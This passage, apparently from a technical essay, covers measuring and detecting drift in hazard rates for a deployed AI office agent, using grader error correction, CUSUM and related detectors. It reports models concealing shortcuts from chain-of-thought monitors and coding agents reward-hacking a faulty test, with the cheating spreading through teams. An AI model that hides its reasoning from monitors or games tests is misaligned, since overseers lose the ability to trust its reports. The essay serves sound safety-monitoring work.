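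Manickavasagam used a model to sample content more heavily if it was likely to break a policy or had many views. A language model labelled the sample, and the team checked its labels against a set with known answers. Each item's chance of selection is known, so the system can correct for the uneven sampling. The system has run daily for over a year, but the company keeps the violation rates confidential.

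For the office agent, suppose a score that takes little compute marks 10,000 of the week's sessions as suspicious, including 36 of the 40 cases of B. The developer grades 5,000 of the suspicious sessions and 5,000 of the other 990,000. Each case found in the first group counts as 2, and each case found in the second counts as 198. The estimate is right on average, with a standard error of about 29 cases, compared with 63 for a simple random sample of the same size. Nearly all the error comes from the 4 cases not marked as suspicious. In most weeks the sample contains none of them, but when it contains one, the estimate rises by 198.

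If the developer records the selection probabilities, an update to the score changes how noisy the estimate is but not its average. An update to the grader can change the average, so it is a much greater risk to the series.

### How grader errors swamp a rare hazard

Suppose a cheap grader checks every session. It flags 95% of sessions that contain hazard B (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of harmless sessions (its false-positive rate). In a launch week, it flags 38 of the 40 sessions that contain the hazard and about 1,000 of the 999,960 harmless ones, so fewer than 4% of the sessions it flags contain the hazard.

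| Illustrative figures | Real cases flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch week | 38 | 1,000 | 1,038 |
| Hazard B doubles | 76 | 1,000 | 1,076 |
| False-positive rate rises to 0.104% | 38 | 1,040 | 1,078 |

The last two rows are practically the same, although the hazard doubled in one and did not change in the other. A rise of 0.004 percentage points in the false-positive rate could come from a supplier's small update to the grading model, or from a customer that starts using email templates with phrases like "ignore my previous message". OpenAI has met the same problem in its mental-health statistics, and warns in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that even small differences in measurement can significantly affect the reported numbers for such rare events.

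The standard correction for grader error is the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI graders. Let θ be the true share of sessions with the hazard, p the share that the grader flags, S its sensitivity and F its false-positive rate. The flags consist of real cases that the grader caught and harmless sessions that it flagged by mistake:

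p = S × θ + F × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − F) ÷ (S − F)

For the launch week, this is (0.001038 − 0.001) ÷ (0.95 − 0.001), or 40 per million, which is correct. But the estimate is accurate only if F is known very precisely. If the false-positive rate has risen to 0.104% and the developer still uses 0.1%, the formula gives 82 per million. If the rate has fallen to 0.096%, it gives −2 per million.

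Negative estimates also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often AI recommenders suggest items that are not in a catalogue. For one catalogue, only three human labels could be used to estimate the judge's specificity (one minus its false-positive rate), and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

Labelling more harmless sessions by hand would take far too long. To measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.004 percentage points, people would need to check about 625,000 harmless sessions, and the corrected frequency would still have a standard error of about 42 per million. Real calibration sets are much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared peer reviews of scientific papers, using GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments made similar points.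 On pairs with known answers, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the model flags less than 3.2% of pairs. A grader calibrated this way would always give a corrected rate of zero for hazard B.

A grader can have this problem and still score well on Youden's J, a common summary of quality that equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one. J is also the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, and the variance of the corrected estimate grows in proportion to 1/J² (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*). The office agent's grader has an excellent J of 0.949. But J weights a percentage point of sensitivity the same as a percentage point of specificity. For hazard B, losing a point of sensitivity removes 0.4 flags a week, while losing a point of specificity adds 10,000.

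### Keeping the measurement steady

The developer can remove one source of false drift by freezing the grader's exact model version, its instructions, its threshold and the format of the logs it receives. OpenAI's graders, described earlier, also have fixed instructions. But a frozen grader can still make more mistakes when the traffic changes, as with the new email templates, and suppliers eventually retire old models.

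The developer can check that the grader is frozen by regrading a fixed reference set each week, for example 100,000 harmless sessions and 100 sessions with hazard B. If the grader flagged 100 of the harmless sessions last week and 104 this week, either something in the pipeline has changed or the grader's answers vary randomly. The developer can measure that randomness by grading the set twice on the same day. Two separate random samples couldn't reveal such a small change, because chance alone would typically make their counts differ by about 14. To detect a change, the developer only has to check the sessions whose label flipped by hand, not all 100,000.

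The most powerful remedy is a second grading stage, in which a slower and more careful grader rereads only the 1,038 flagged sessions. If it keeps 95% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones, about 36 real cases and 10 false ones remain, few enough for a person to read. Doubling hazard B would then add 36 flags to those remaining after the second stage, while a rise in the first grader's false-positive rate to 0.104% would add only 0.4. The 1% is a demanding assumption, since the second grader has to reject the same sessions that the first one wrongly flagged, but the method still helps if the true figure is several times higher.

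After a person has removed the remaining false cases, the developer divides the 36 real ones by the combined sensitivity of the two stages, about 90%, and gets 40 again. The result no longer depends on the false-positive rate. It still depends on sensitivity, but errors in that estimate affect it much less. If the developer overestimates sensitivity by a tenth, the frequency comes out about a tenth too low.

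Measuring sensitivity requires known cases of the hazard. If the developer collects them from the grader's past flags, they will be the kind the grader finds easily, and its sensitivity will look too high. Customer complaints, security researchers and staff who write test attacks are better sources. The developer can add copies of these cases to the weekly queue and count how many are flagged by the end.

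People who check the grader should not see its answer before giving their own. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the grader's answer, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls human labels towards it. Human findings also need checking. In one batch of conversations, reviewers working with Zhang and colleagues raised 147 suspected issues, and a second reviewer, whose job was to refute them, confirmed 85.

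When the grader has to change, the developer should run the old and new versions side by side for several weeks. Suppose over four weeks the old version finds 144 cases and the new one finds 180, with 132 in common. People read the 60 sessions on which the versions disagree. If the 48 new cases are real, the new grader is more sensitive, and the developer can multiply the old figures by about 1.25 to make them comparable with the new ones. If they are harmless, the new grader adds about 12 false cases a week, which the developer should subtract from the new figures. Multiplying the old figures would be a mistake in that case, because the number of false cases depends on the volume of harmless traffic, not on how common the hazard is.

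Each weekly estimate also needs an uncertainty range that includes the grader's errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* uses the bootstrap for this. The researchers redrew their 82 papers at random with replacement, redrew the classifier's sensitivity and specificity according to how many test cases were used to measure each, recalculated the corrected rate, and repeated this 10,000 times. They redrew whole papers because comments on the same paper are related. For the office agent, the equivalent is to redraw whole customers, since an attacker who targets one company may plant text in dozens of its sessions.

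### When a new agent makes the grader less sensitive

A frozen grader's accuracy can also change when developers replace the agent it grades. Fiedler had the same AI judge mark two models' answers to biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The judge's J was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's, which is barely better than guessing. When Fiedler calibrated judges on one model and reused the calibration for another, one comparison ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. A weekly hazard series could be wrong in the same way after the developer releases a new version of the agent.

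Graders that read the agent's written reasoning are especially vulnerable to this. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, found that they can catch far more cheating than graders that see only actions and outputs, but training can change what a model writes down. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a safety report published in October 2026, describes a small training run, not used for any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while shortcut-related vocabulary in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning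 shortcuts about as often as before.

Suppose a grader catches 90% of the shortcuts that a model mentions and 30% of those it doesn't. With Google's figures, its overall sensitivity would fall from 83% to 68%. If the true number of shortcuts rose by 26%, the developer's weekly count of flags would rise by only 3%.

Google's result comes from one training run with an unusual fault, but there are signs of a wider trend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), newer models can solve harder problems without visible reasoning and can better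 control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Tests that ask models to do this don't measure how often they do it in ordinary use, so a developer can't calculate a correction factor from these results.

This is another reason to define hazard situations by what the agent encountered. Hazard B is visible in the email or web page the agent read, however little the agent writes. Hazard A is visible in the delete command and the state of the files, and hazard C in the payment request and the customer's records. Graders may still need the written reasoning to find out why an agent failed, so the incident count depends more on how much the agent writes than the hazard count does.

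The developer cannot detect this kind of sensitivity loss with an old reference set, because it contains only the old agent's sessions. After each release, the developer can give the new agent the same planted emails in a simulated office and check how many of the new sessions the grader flags.

### Privacy limits and missing logs

Some customers forbid the developer to store or read their sessions, which leaves gaps in the logs. OpenAI's studies of ChatGPT and Codex had similar gaps. These customers probably differ from the rest. Banks and law firms, for example, may have stricter privacy terms and attract more attackers.

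Suppose 80% of the office agent's sessions have readable logs, and hazard B has a frequency of 30 per million in those sessions and 80 per million in the other 20%. The overall frequency is then 40 per million. If the unreadable share grows to 40%, the overall frequency rises to 50, but the frequency measured from readable logs stays at 30.

The developer should publish a coverage figure with every estimate, giving the share of sessions it could read. Billing records usually show how many sessions customers ran and which tools they connected, even when the sessions themselves cannot be read. The developer can use these records to reweight the readable sessions to match the whole population in customer size, connected tools and permission settings. This corrects for differences that the records capture, but not for others, such as how attractive a bank is to attackers. Some customers may agree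 to run the grader on their own computers and send back only weekly totals, but someone would then have to confirm that they all run the same version.

Deletion rules also limit what a developer can correct later. If it erases logs after 30 days, it cannot apply a new definition or grader to last year's sessions. It has to run the old and new versions on the same logs before deleting them, and build the reference set from synthetic sessions or ones that customers have agreed to share.

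Logs can also go missing by accident, and the missing ones are not a random sample. A session that crashes may never upload its log. An agent that wrongly deletes a home directory may also delete the local record of the deletion. Logs from laptops that were offline arrive late, so the latest week's hazard count tends to be too low at first. The developer can compare the number of sessions started with the number of logs received, and hold back each week's estimate until nearly all the logs have arrived. A week with no logs should appear in the series as a gap, because a zero would look like a week without hazards.

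### Finding hazards that nobody counts

Everything so far assumes that the developer already has a list of hazards, but such a list can miss many of them. Zhang and colleagues report that human reviewers found 30 recurring kinds of problem in the ordering agent, and the AI judge had no category for 15 of them, including problems with allergies and out-of-stock items. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic check meant to stop faulty versions flagged nothing, while people confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan–Gladen formula cannot correct for this, because a flag rate of zero doesn't show how many cases the check missed.

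That failure happened mostly because the check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and did not use the judge's scores. The judge had written a note about a suspected bug in 125 of the 220 conversations mentioned above. An open-ended audit uses such notes. Each week, a grader or a person reads a sample of sessions and answers a broad question in free text, such as what could have gone seriously wrong. People then read the answers and look for kinds of danger that are not on the list. The automated audit in OpenAI's deployment simulation has the same purpose.

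Clustering can help when there are too many sessions to read. A model turns a short summary of each session into a list of numbers, with similar sessions getting similar numbers, and a program groups them. The developer then reads a few sessions from each group that is new or growing fast. This works well for spotting new kinds of work, such as when a finance department suddenly starts using the agent, but not for rare hazards, because a sample of 10,000 sessions would probably contain no cases of hazard B. The developer is more likely to notice rare hazards by clustering the free-text notes from audits, or only the sessions with an irreversible action.

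Developers can spot a hazard before it first occurs by reviewing newly connected tools. Each week, the developer lists every tool that customers connected for the first time and asks what harm a mistaken call could do. In the office example, this would catch the ability to share folders outside the company on the day it went live. The review should also cover combinations of tools, because adding one tool to an agent that already has another can create a danger that neither poses alone. Stein points out that an agent is more likely to meet planted instructions if it can browse the open web, but can act on them only if it also has a tool for acting, such as one that sends email.

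Public tool listings can give even earlier warning. Stein's data include an unofficial Google Calendar server from 5 December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chat service in April 2025, and OpenAI followed in August. Anyone watching the listings had four to eight months before these launches to think about what an agent might do wrong with a calendar.

The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how much these methods have left undiscovered. If a developer has examined N random sessions, and N₁ kinds of situation appeared exactly once, the chance that the next session is of a kind not yet seen is about

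N₁ ÷ N

To see why, suppose we remove one session from the sample and check whether its kind appears among the rest. It is missing only if that kind occurred once, so N₁ of the N sessions would have been of a kind not seen in the others.

Suppose an open-ended audit of 50,000 sessions finds hazard A 20 times and hazard B twice. It also finds three new kinds of danger once each: a confidential folder shared outside the company, a meeting invitation sent to a rival firm, and an overwritten contract template. All other sessions are ordinary and of kinds that appear many times in the sample. The estimated combined rate of kinds missing from the sample is 3 ÷ 50,000, or 60 per million sessions. This includes hazard C, which occurs 4 times per million sessions but did not appear in the sample. The remaining 56 per million would be hazards that nobody has named, and together they would be more common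 than hazard B.

This estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error is approximately √(N₁ + 2N₂) ÷ N, where N₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice, which gives 45 per million here. The estimate also depends on how finely the auditors divide the kinds. If they had grouped the folder and the invitation as "information sent to outsiders", N₁ would fall from 3 to 1. False alarms inflate the estimate. A grader with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag 50 harmless sessions in this sample, and any that looked unique would count as a new kind until a person rejected it. Hazards that the auditors fail to recognise lower the estimate. It also does not cover hazards that next month's tools will bring, because it assumes that the next session comes from the same mix as the sample.

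Once a new hazard has a name and a definition, the developer can add it to the weekly series and apply the definition to any surviving older logs. Weeks before the oldest of those logs should stay blank. If the developer records them as zeros, the hazard will seem to have first appeared in the earliest week checked.

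## Detecting a change in a hazard's rate

At launch, the office agent meets hazard C, a possible payment to the wrong party, an average of 4 times a week. If the cases are independent, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. About 11% of weeks would then have 7 or more cases even with no drift. One such week is therefore weak evidence of a change, but several in a row can be strong evidence.

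A change detector adds up the evidence from week to week and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Raising the threshold lengthens both the false-alarm interval (the average time between alarms when nothing has changed) and the detection delay (the time from a change point to its alarm).

### The CUSUM statistic

The standard detector is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Page wanted a rule that worked well in factory quality control, and the theory came later (Halme and Koivunen, 2026, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*).

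Suppose the developer wants to know if the rate of C doubles from λ₀ = 4 to λ₁ = 8 a week. The Poisson probability of y cases at rate λ is e^(−λ) × λ^y ÷ y!. Dividing the probability at the new rate by the probability at the old one, and taking the logarithm, gives the evidence from one week:

z = y × ln(λ₁ ÷ λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀) = 0.693y − 4

This is positive for 6 or more cases and negative for 5 or fewer. If the developer knew when the change might have started, the total evidence would be the sum of z since that week. The start is unknown, so CUSUM uses whichever start gives the largest sum. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, show that this needs no search, because every candidate sum gains the same new term each week. The running total W follows a simple rule:

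new W = max(0, old W + z)

In the invented data below, the rate doubles at the start of week 5. The threshold is 4.64.

| Week (illustrative figures) | Cases of C | Evidence z | Running total W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1.92 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | +0.85 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 4 | −1.23 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | −0.53 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | +2.24 | 2.24 |
| 6 | 6 | +0.16 | 2.40 |
| 7 | 10 | +2.93 | 5.33 (alarm) |

The 7 cases in week 2 raised the total, but the next week's count brought it back to zero. After the change, the total passed the threshold in the third week. The total was last at zero in week 4, so the developer can estimate that the change happened around week 5.

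### False alarms and delay

The threshold of 4.64 is the natural logarithm of 104, and Wang and Xie prove that it guarantees an average of at least 104 weeks between false alarms. While the hazard's rate is unchanged, the ratio of the two probabilities averages exactly 1 each week. A run of evidence that starts from zero therefore has at most a 1 in e^b chance of reaching a threshold b before it falls back to zero, since otherwise the average ratio would exceed 1. The detector thus needs an average of at least e^b runs, each lasting at least a week, to produce a false alarm.

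After the rate has doubled, the total rises each week by an average of

I = λ₁ × ln(λ₁ ÷ λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀) = 8 × 0.693 − 4 = 1.55

This is the information gained per week, known to statisticians as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The total has to climb to ln 104 at this speed, so

detection delay ≈ ln(false-alarm interval) ÷ information per week = 4.64 ÷ 1.55 = 3.0 weeks

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proved that simple rules of this kind are asymptotically optimal. Any other detector with the same false-alarm interval can shorten the worst-case delay by at most a fraction that approaches zero as the interval grows.

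Delay grows only with the logarithm of the false-alarm interval, so a much longer interval adds little delay. The developer can check this with exact figures by dividing everything by 0.693, so that the detector subtracts 5.77 from each week's count, and then rounding 5.77 to 6. The running total is then a whole number with only a few possible values, which lets the developer calculate both averages exactly.

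| Alarm when the total reaches (illustrative) | False-alarm interval | Average delay after a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
| 5 | 173 weeks | 3.1 weeks |
| 7 | 805 weeks | 4.1 weeks |

Each extra case in the threshold slightly more than doubles the false-alarm interval and adds about half a week of delay.

The size of the change and the number of cases matter much more. The next table uses Lorden's formula with a false-alarm interval of 104 weeks.

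| Change in cases a week (illustrative) | Information per week | Delay by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| C from 4 to 8 | 1.55 | 3 weeks |
| C from 4 to 6 | 0.43 | 11 weeks |
| C from 4 to 2 | 0.61 | 8 weeks |
| C from 4 to 40 | 56 | first week's count |
| B from 40 to 80 | 15 | first week's count |
| A from 400 to 440 | 1.94 | 2.4 weeks |
| C from 4 to 8, with 5% of sessions audited | 0.077 | 60 weeks |

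When the payments connector raises C from 4 to 40 a week, the change is obvious without a statistical test. A 10% rise in file deletions is about as easy to detect as a doubling of payment hazards, because deletions are a hundred times as common. Detecting a fall in C requires a second detector, for which the evidence for a halving is 2 − 0.693y.

The last row is for an audit that reads only a small random sample of sessions. It finds 0.2 cases a week before the change and 0.4 after it, so each week gives a twentieth of the information that a full count would. The 60-week delay in the table is too long, because Lorden's formula is accurate only when the false-alarm interval is much longer than the delay, and here the two are similar. By exact calculation, a detector with a false-alarm interval of 127 weeks would take about 20 weeks to notice the doubling, which is still a long time to train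 on the wrong weight. By Lorden's formula, a grader that reads every session and finds 90% of the cases would reduce the delay to 3.3 weeks, or to about 11 weeks if 10 false flags a week remained in the count.

### Setting the baseline

The calculations so far assume that the old rate is exactly 4, but the developer has to estimate it. If the true rate were 5, twelve weeks of counts would still average 4 or less about 7% of the time. A developer who then set the alarm at a total of 5 would expect a false alarm every 173 weeks but get one every 29.

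Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, studied this problem with reports of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, among returning travellers. They estimated a baseline for each of 86 countries from three years of data, then ran the detectors on the following seven years. When they treated the estimated baselines as exact, the detectors raised 26 alarms, 12 of them false. They then set each threshold as if the baseline were at the top of its confidence interval. This reduced the alarms to 10, one of them false, but it also reduced the number of real outbreaks detected from 14 to 9. For the office agent, 48 cases in 12 weeks give an estimate of 4 a week, with an upper 95% limit of about 5.1. The developer would use that upper limit to set the threshold.

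Heidema and colleagues also warn that their counts could rise because more people travelled. For an agent, the equivalent is growth in sessions. If n is the number of sessions in millions, the evidence becomes 0.693y − 4n. A week with 6 cases in 1.5 million sessions then counts against a change (−1.84), because 6 is exactly the number expected at the old rate. Without the correction, the same week would count slightly in favour of a change.

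Regular cycles need similar treatment. In the earlier month-end invoice example, a detector with a constant baseline of 40 would raise an alarm every month. *Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality* (2020) adapts CUSUM to seasonal counts, using call-centre data as its example. The office agent's developer could use a baseline of 25 for quiet weeks and 85 for the last week of the month.

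### Detectors with other assumptions

CUSUM needs both the old rate and a new rate to test for. If the developer sets it to detect a doubling and the rate rises only to 5.5, the evidence for a doubling averages −0.19 a week, so the detector may take a very long time to respond.

An even simpler rule uses only the current week's count, as in the control charts that Walter Shewhart designed for factories in the 1920s. On average, an alarm set at 10 or more cases gives a false alarm every 123 weeks and detects a doubling in 3.5 weeks, only slightly slower than CUSUM. But it takes an average of 12 weeks to detect a rise from 4 to 6 cases a week, while a CUSUM designed for that rise takes about 7 and gives a false alarm every 108 weeks.

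The **generalised likelihood ratio** method assumes a known old rate and Poisson counts, but allows a change of any size. For every possible starting week, it estimates the new rate from the data since then and calculates the evidence for that rate. If m is the average count over n weeks, the evidence is n × (m × ln(m ÷ λ₀) − (m − λ₀)). Weeks 5 to 7 in the example had 25 cases, so m is 8.33 and the evidence is 5.35, almost the same as CUSUM's. The threshold has to be higher, because testing every size of change creates more chances for a false alarm. The method also needs a window of past data, which according to Wang and Xie should cover at least ln(false-alarm interval) ÷ I for the smallest change of interest. For a 50% rise in C, that is about 11 weeks.

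Searching a few fixed windows, such as the last 1, 2, 4 and 8 weeks, takes less computation than searching every window, but it can miss a rise that fits none of them. *Poisson-FOCuS* (2022) found that an efficient search of every window detected more of the simulated gamma-ray bursts that fell between the fixed windows. Satellites need this efficient search because they count photons many times a second and have little computing power. With weekly counts, a developer can try every window without it.

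In **Bayesian detection**, the developer supplies the probability that a change begins in any given week, and the detector calculates the probability that one has already happened. With a 1% chance each week and the same two rates as before, the calculated probability for the invented data is 18% after week 5, 21% after week 6 and 84% after week 7. If the developer raises an alarm at 80%, the chance that it comes before any change is at most 20%, provided the assumptions hold. In a simulation by Halme and Koivunen, CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, but the Bayesian tests were faster for many change points later in the series.

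The prior can include what the developer knows. If a new tool launched in week 5 and the developer gave that week a 20% chance of a change, the probability of a change would already be 71% after week 5. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) extends this method to repeated changes by tracking a probability for every possible time since the last change. This suits a hazard whose rate keeps moving, but the results depend on a prior that the developer may have little evidence for.

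ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent data, compares the older and newer parts at many possible splits, and drops the older part when the averages differ by more than chance would explain. It needs no baseline or target rate, but it assumes that values stay within a fixed range and are independent while the rate is steady. Its basic test doesn't account for how rare an event is, so it would need roughly 300 billion new sessions, or 6,000 years of the office agent's traffic, to tell 4 in a million from 8 in a million. A variant that uses the observed variance needs far fewer. ADWIN is better suited to common events. It could detect a rise from 20% to 22% in the share of sessions with a payment tool after about 12,500 new sessions.

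**E-detectors** keep their false-alarm guarantee under weaker assumptions, without requiring independent observations or a particular distribution. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) defines one as a non-negative running score. As long as nothing has changed, the score's expected value at stopping is no more than the expected number of observations so far, whatever rule is used to decide when to stop. With weekly observations, if the alarm sounds when the score reaches 104, its expected value then is at least 104, so the expected wait for a false alarm must be at least 104 weeks.

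Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's margins of victory and defeat, which fit no standard distribution. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the average margin before any change was −1 or lower. They detected an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team.

For hazard C, one such score is

new M = (old M + 1) × (1 + 0.2 × (y − 4))

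The only assumption is that, before a change, each week's expected count, given everything that came before, is at most 4. On the invented data, M reaches 47 in week 7, when CUSUM raises its alarm. If the next two weeks have 8 cases each, M reaches 159 in week 9. In this example, the weaker assumption delays the alarm by two weeks.

### Many hazards at once

A developer may run a separate detector for each hazard, both overall and within different groups of users. Fifty detectors with a false-alarm interval of 104 weeks would together give a false alarm about every two weeks, and people would soon start ignoring the alarms.

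The easiest remedy is to lengthen each interval fifty-fold, to 5,200 weeks, so that the whole set gives one false alarm every 104 weeks on average. The delay for a doubling of C then rises from 3.0 to 5.5 weeks. The developer can also divide the false alarms unequally. If C gets half of them because its incidents are so severe, its interval is 208 weeks and its delay 3.5 weeks. The other 49 detectors then need intervals of about 10,200 weeks, which means a delay of 6.0 weeks for a hazard as rare as C.

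Another approach is to control the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false. But Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, found that a detector with a finite false-alarm interval will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing ever changes. At that point, 100% of the reported changes are false, however long the interval is.

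They therefore divide the error rate by the expected length of monitoring, a measure they call "error over patience". A developer who monitors for a year on average and accepts a false discovery rate of 10% would set the limit at 0.10 ÷ 52, or 1 in 520 per week. The developer runs an e-detector on each hazard and ranks the scores. With 50 hazards, if only one hazard's rate rises, it needs a score of 50 × 520 = 26,000 to be flagged. If five rise together, each needs a fifth of that, 5,200. This makes it easier to detect a change that affects several hazards, such as a new tool that can both delete files and send them to outsiders. The guarantee holds even if the hazards are not independent, provided each score remains valid for someone who can see all the data.

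### Tests on the mix of uses

The developer can also check whether the overall mix of tasks has changed. Tasks are much more common than hazards, so the developer may notice a new kind of task before it has produced enough hazards to show a change in their rate.

*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, which Microsoft runs on an office software suite with hundreds of millions of users. Staff cannot read the users' requests, so a language model inside the protected system labels each request by attributes such as intent, subject and urgency, and only the labels leave the system. There are 21 kinds of label, including four that the system measures directly, such as word count. The system totals the labels every day.

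For each kind of label, ProxyDrift calculates the Jensen–Shannon distance between the mix of categories in real traffic and the mix in a test set. The distance is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The system shuffles the test set's shares among the categories 50,000 times to find the average distance expected by chance. The label's score is 1 minus the ratio of the measured distance to that average. The overall score gives more weight to labels that experts consider important and less to labels that repeat information from others.

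An old, hand-built test set for creating Excel files matched a week of April 2026 traffic poorly, scoring only 0.284, while a synthetic set built to match the traffic scored 0.917. The Excel agent's accuracy rating was 4.29 out of 5 on the old set and 3.71 on the synthetic one, so the outdated mix had made the agent look better than it was. This is good evidence that a mismatch matters, but Levit and colleagues did not measure how often the score would give false alarms or how quickly it would respond to a change.

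Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, propose specific alarm thresholds. Their system groups conversations by topic and regroups them if the Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of the distance above) between one batch and the next exceeds 0.05. It also raises an alarm if the data on a topic's quality are more than 10 times as probable under a change as under no change, or if the share of conversations that fit no topic keeps growing. Morandi and Viswanathan leave testing these rules to future work.

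The 0.05 threshold needs testing because it could miss large changes. If finance tasks tripled from 2% to 6% of the office agent's sessions, 40,000 more sessions a week would involve finance, but the divergence would be 0.008, well below the threshold. A jump from 2% to 20% would give only 0.07. If the share instead rose by 2 percentage points a week, no weekly comparison would exceed 0.003, so the alarm would never sound. The threshold could also cause false alarms in small batches, since two random samples of 200 conversations from the same traffic, spread evenly over 50 topics, would differ by roughly 0.09 from chance alone.

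Comparing each week's mix with the mix when the developer last set the weights would reveal gradual change. To set a threshold that suits the batch size, the developer can repeatedly draw pairs of batches from a period without drift and measure how much the batches in each pair differ.

A test for changes in the mix of uses cannot replace hazard counts. When hazard C rises from 4 to 40 per million sessions, the divergence between the old and new proportions of sessions with the hazard is only about 0.00001, which the test could miss. The same mix of uses can also become more dangerous, for example when users let the agent act without approval.

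### Clustered cases

Poisson detectors assume that one case does not make another more likely. Agents that share files, messages or memory can break this assumption.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on cheating in groups of coding agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at the test and to report any task they could not complete. With the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% after seeing only honest work.

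Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Every agent had the faulty test in every round, so the number of hazard situations stayed constant. The model did not change either, yet incidents nearly tripled.

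The results are strong evidence that cheating can spread, because in many of the experiments Vaid changed only what the agents saw. They are weaker evidence of how often it spreads in use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and all the tasks were programming problems. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

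Hazard situations can cluster too. If a supplier's bank details are wrong in a shared list, every agent that pays the supplier meets hazard C. Suppose the cases come in batches of 4, with an average of one batch a week. The weekly count still averages 4, but its variance is four times as large. The detector would then give a false alarm about every 12 weeks instead of every 173.

The developer can deal with this by counting batches. The detector would count all cases from the same shared list, attacker or team record as one event, though every case would still count towards the hazard frequency. Detection would take longer because there would be fewer events. By Lorden's formula, a rise from one batch a week to two would take 12 weeks to detect.

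When cases are hard to group, the developer can use a negative binomial distribution, which has an extra parameter for variance above the mean. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks* tested a negative binomial CUSUM on Ross River virus in Western Australia, against three versions of EARS, a common outbreak detector. At false-alarm rates below 1%, the CUSUM's median score was 0.0095 to 0.0099 out of a possible 0.01, depending on how many days of data it used. The EARS versions scored 0.0011 to 0.0061.

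The e-detector above also tolerates batches, since it makes an assumption only about the average. It fails when cases spread from one week to the next, because a bad week then raises the next week's expected count above 4.

An alarm caused by spreading reflects a real outbreak, but it may not call for new training weights. In Vaid's networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem. Warnings from honest agents kept the share of cheaters at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. The developer should first look for a common source and remove it. If the rate stays high afterwards, the weights probably need to change.

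### When no detector is needed

Because the developer knows the date on which the payments connector goes live, it can compare the counts before and after that date instead of using a detector, which searches for a change at an unknown time. For example, it could decide in advance to add up the counts from the first two weeks. At the old rate, the expected total is 8, and the chance of 14 or more is 3%. If the rate has doubled, that chance is 73%. If the rate has risen tenfold, the total will be around 80.

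A gradual launch gives an even better comparison. Suppose the developer first gives the connector to a random tenth of customers. That group would meet hazard C 0.4 times a week at the old rate and 4 times at the new one. The other customers go through the same week without the connector, so a month-end peak or a wave of attacks would affect both groups. The developer can estimate the new rate before most customers have the connector.

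Other companies' changes can have known dates too, such as when a supplier announces a new version of a file tool. The detectors are for unannounced changes, such as a new kind of attack or a customer's decision to move its finance department onto the agent. After a launch, the developer should give the detector for C a new baseline, or it will keep raising alarms about a known change.

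## Re-estimating frequencies and setting new weights

An alarm shows that a hazard has become more or less common. To set a new training weight, the developer also has to estimate the new frequency. Suppose the payments connector has been live for two weeks, in which the office agent handled 2 million sessions. For wrong payments (hazard C), the illustrative calculation goes like this:

1. Count the confirmed cases. The graders flag 68 real cases, and people confirm them.
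2. Correct for missed cases. Test cases planted in the queue show that the graders catch 90%, so there were about 76 cases, or 38 per million sessions.
3. Multiply by severity, which gives 38 × 50 = 1,900.
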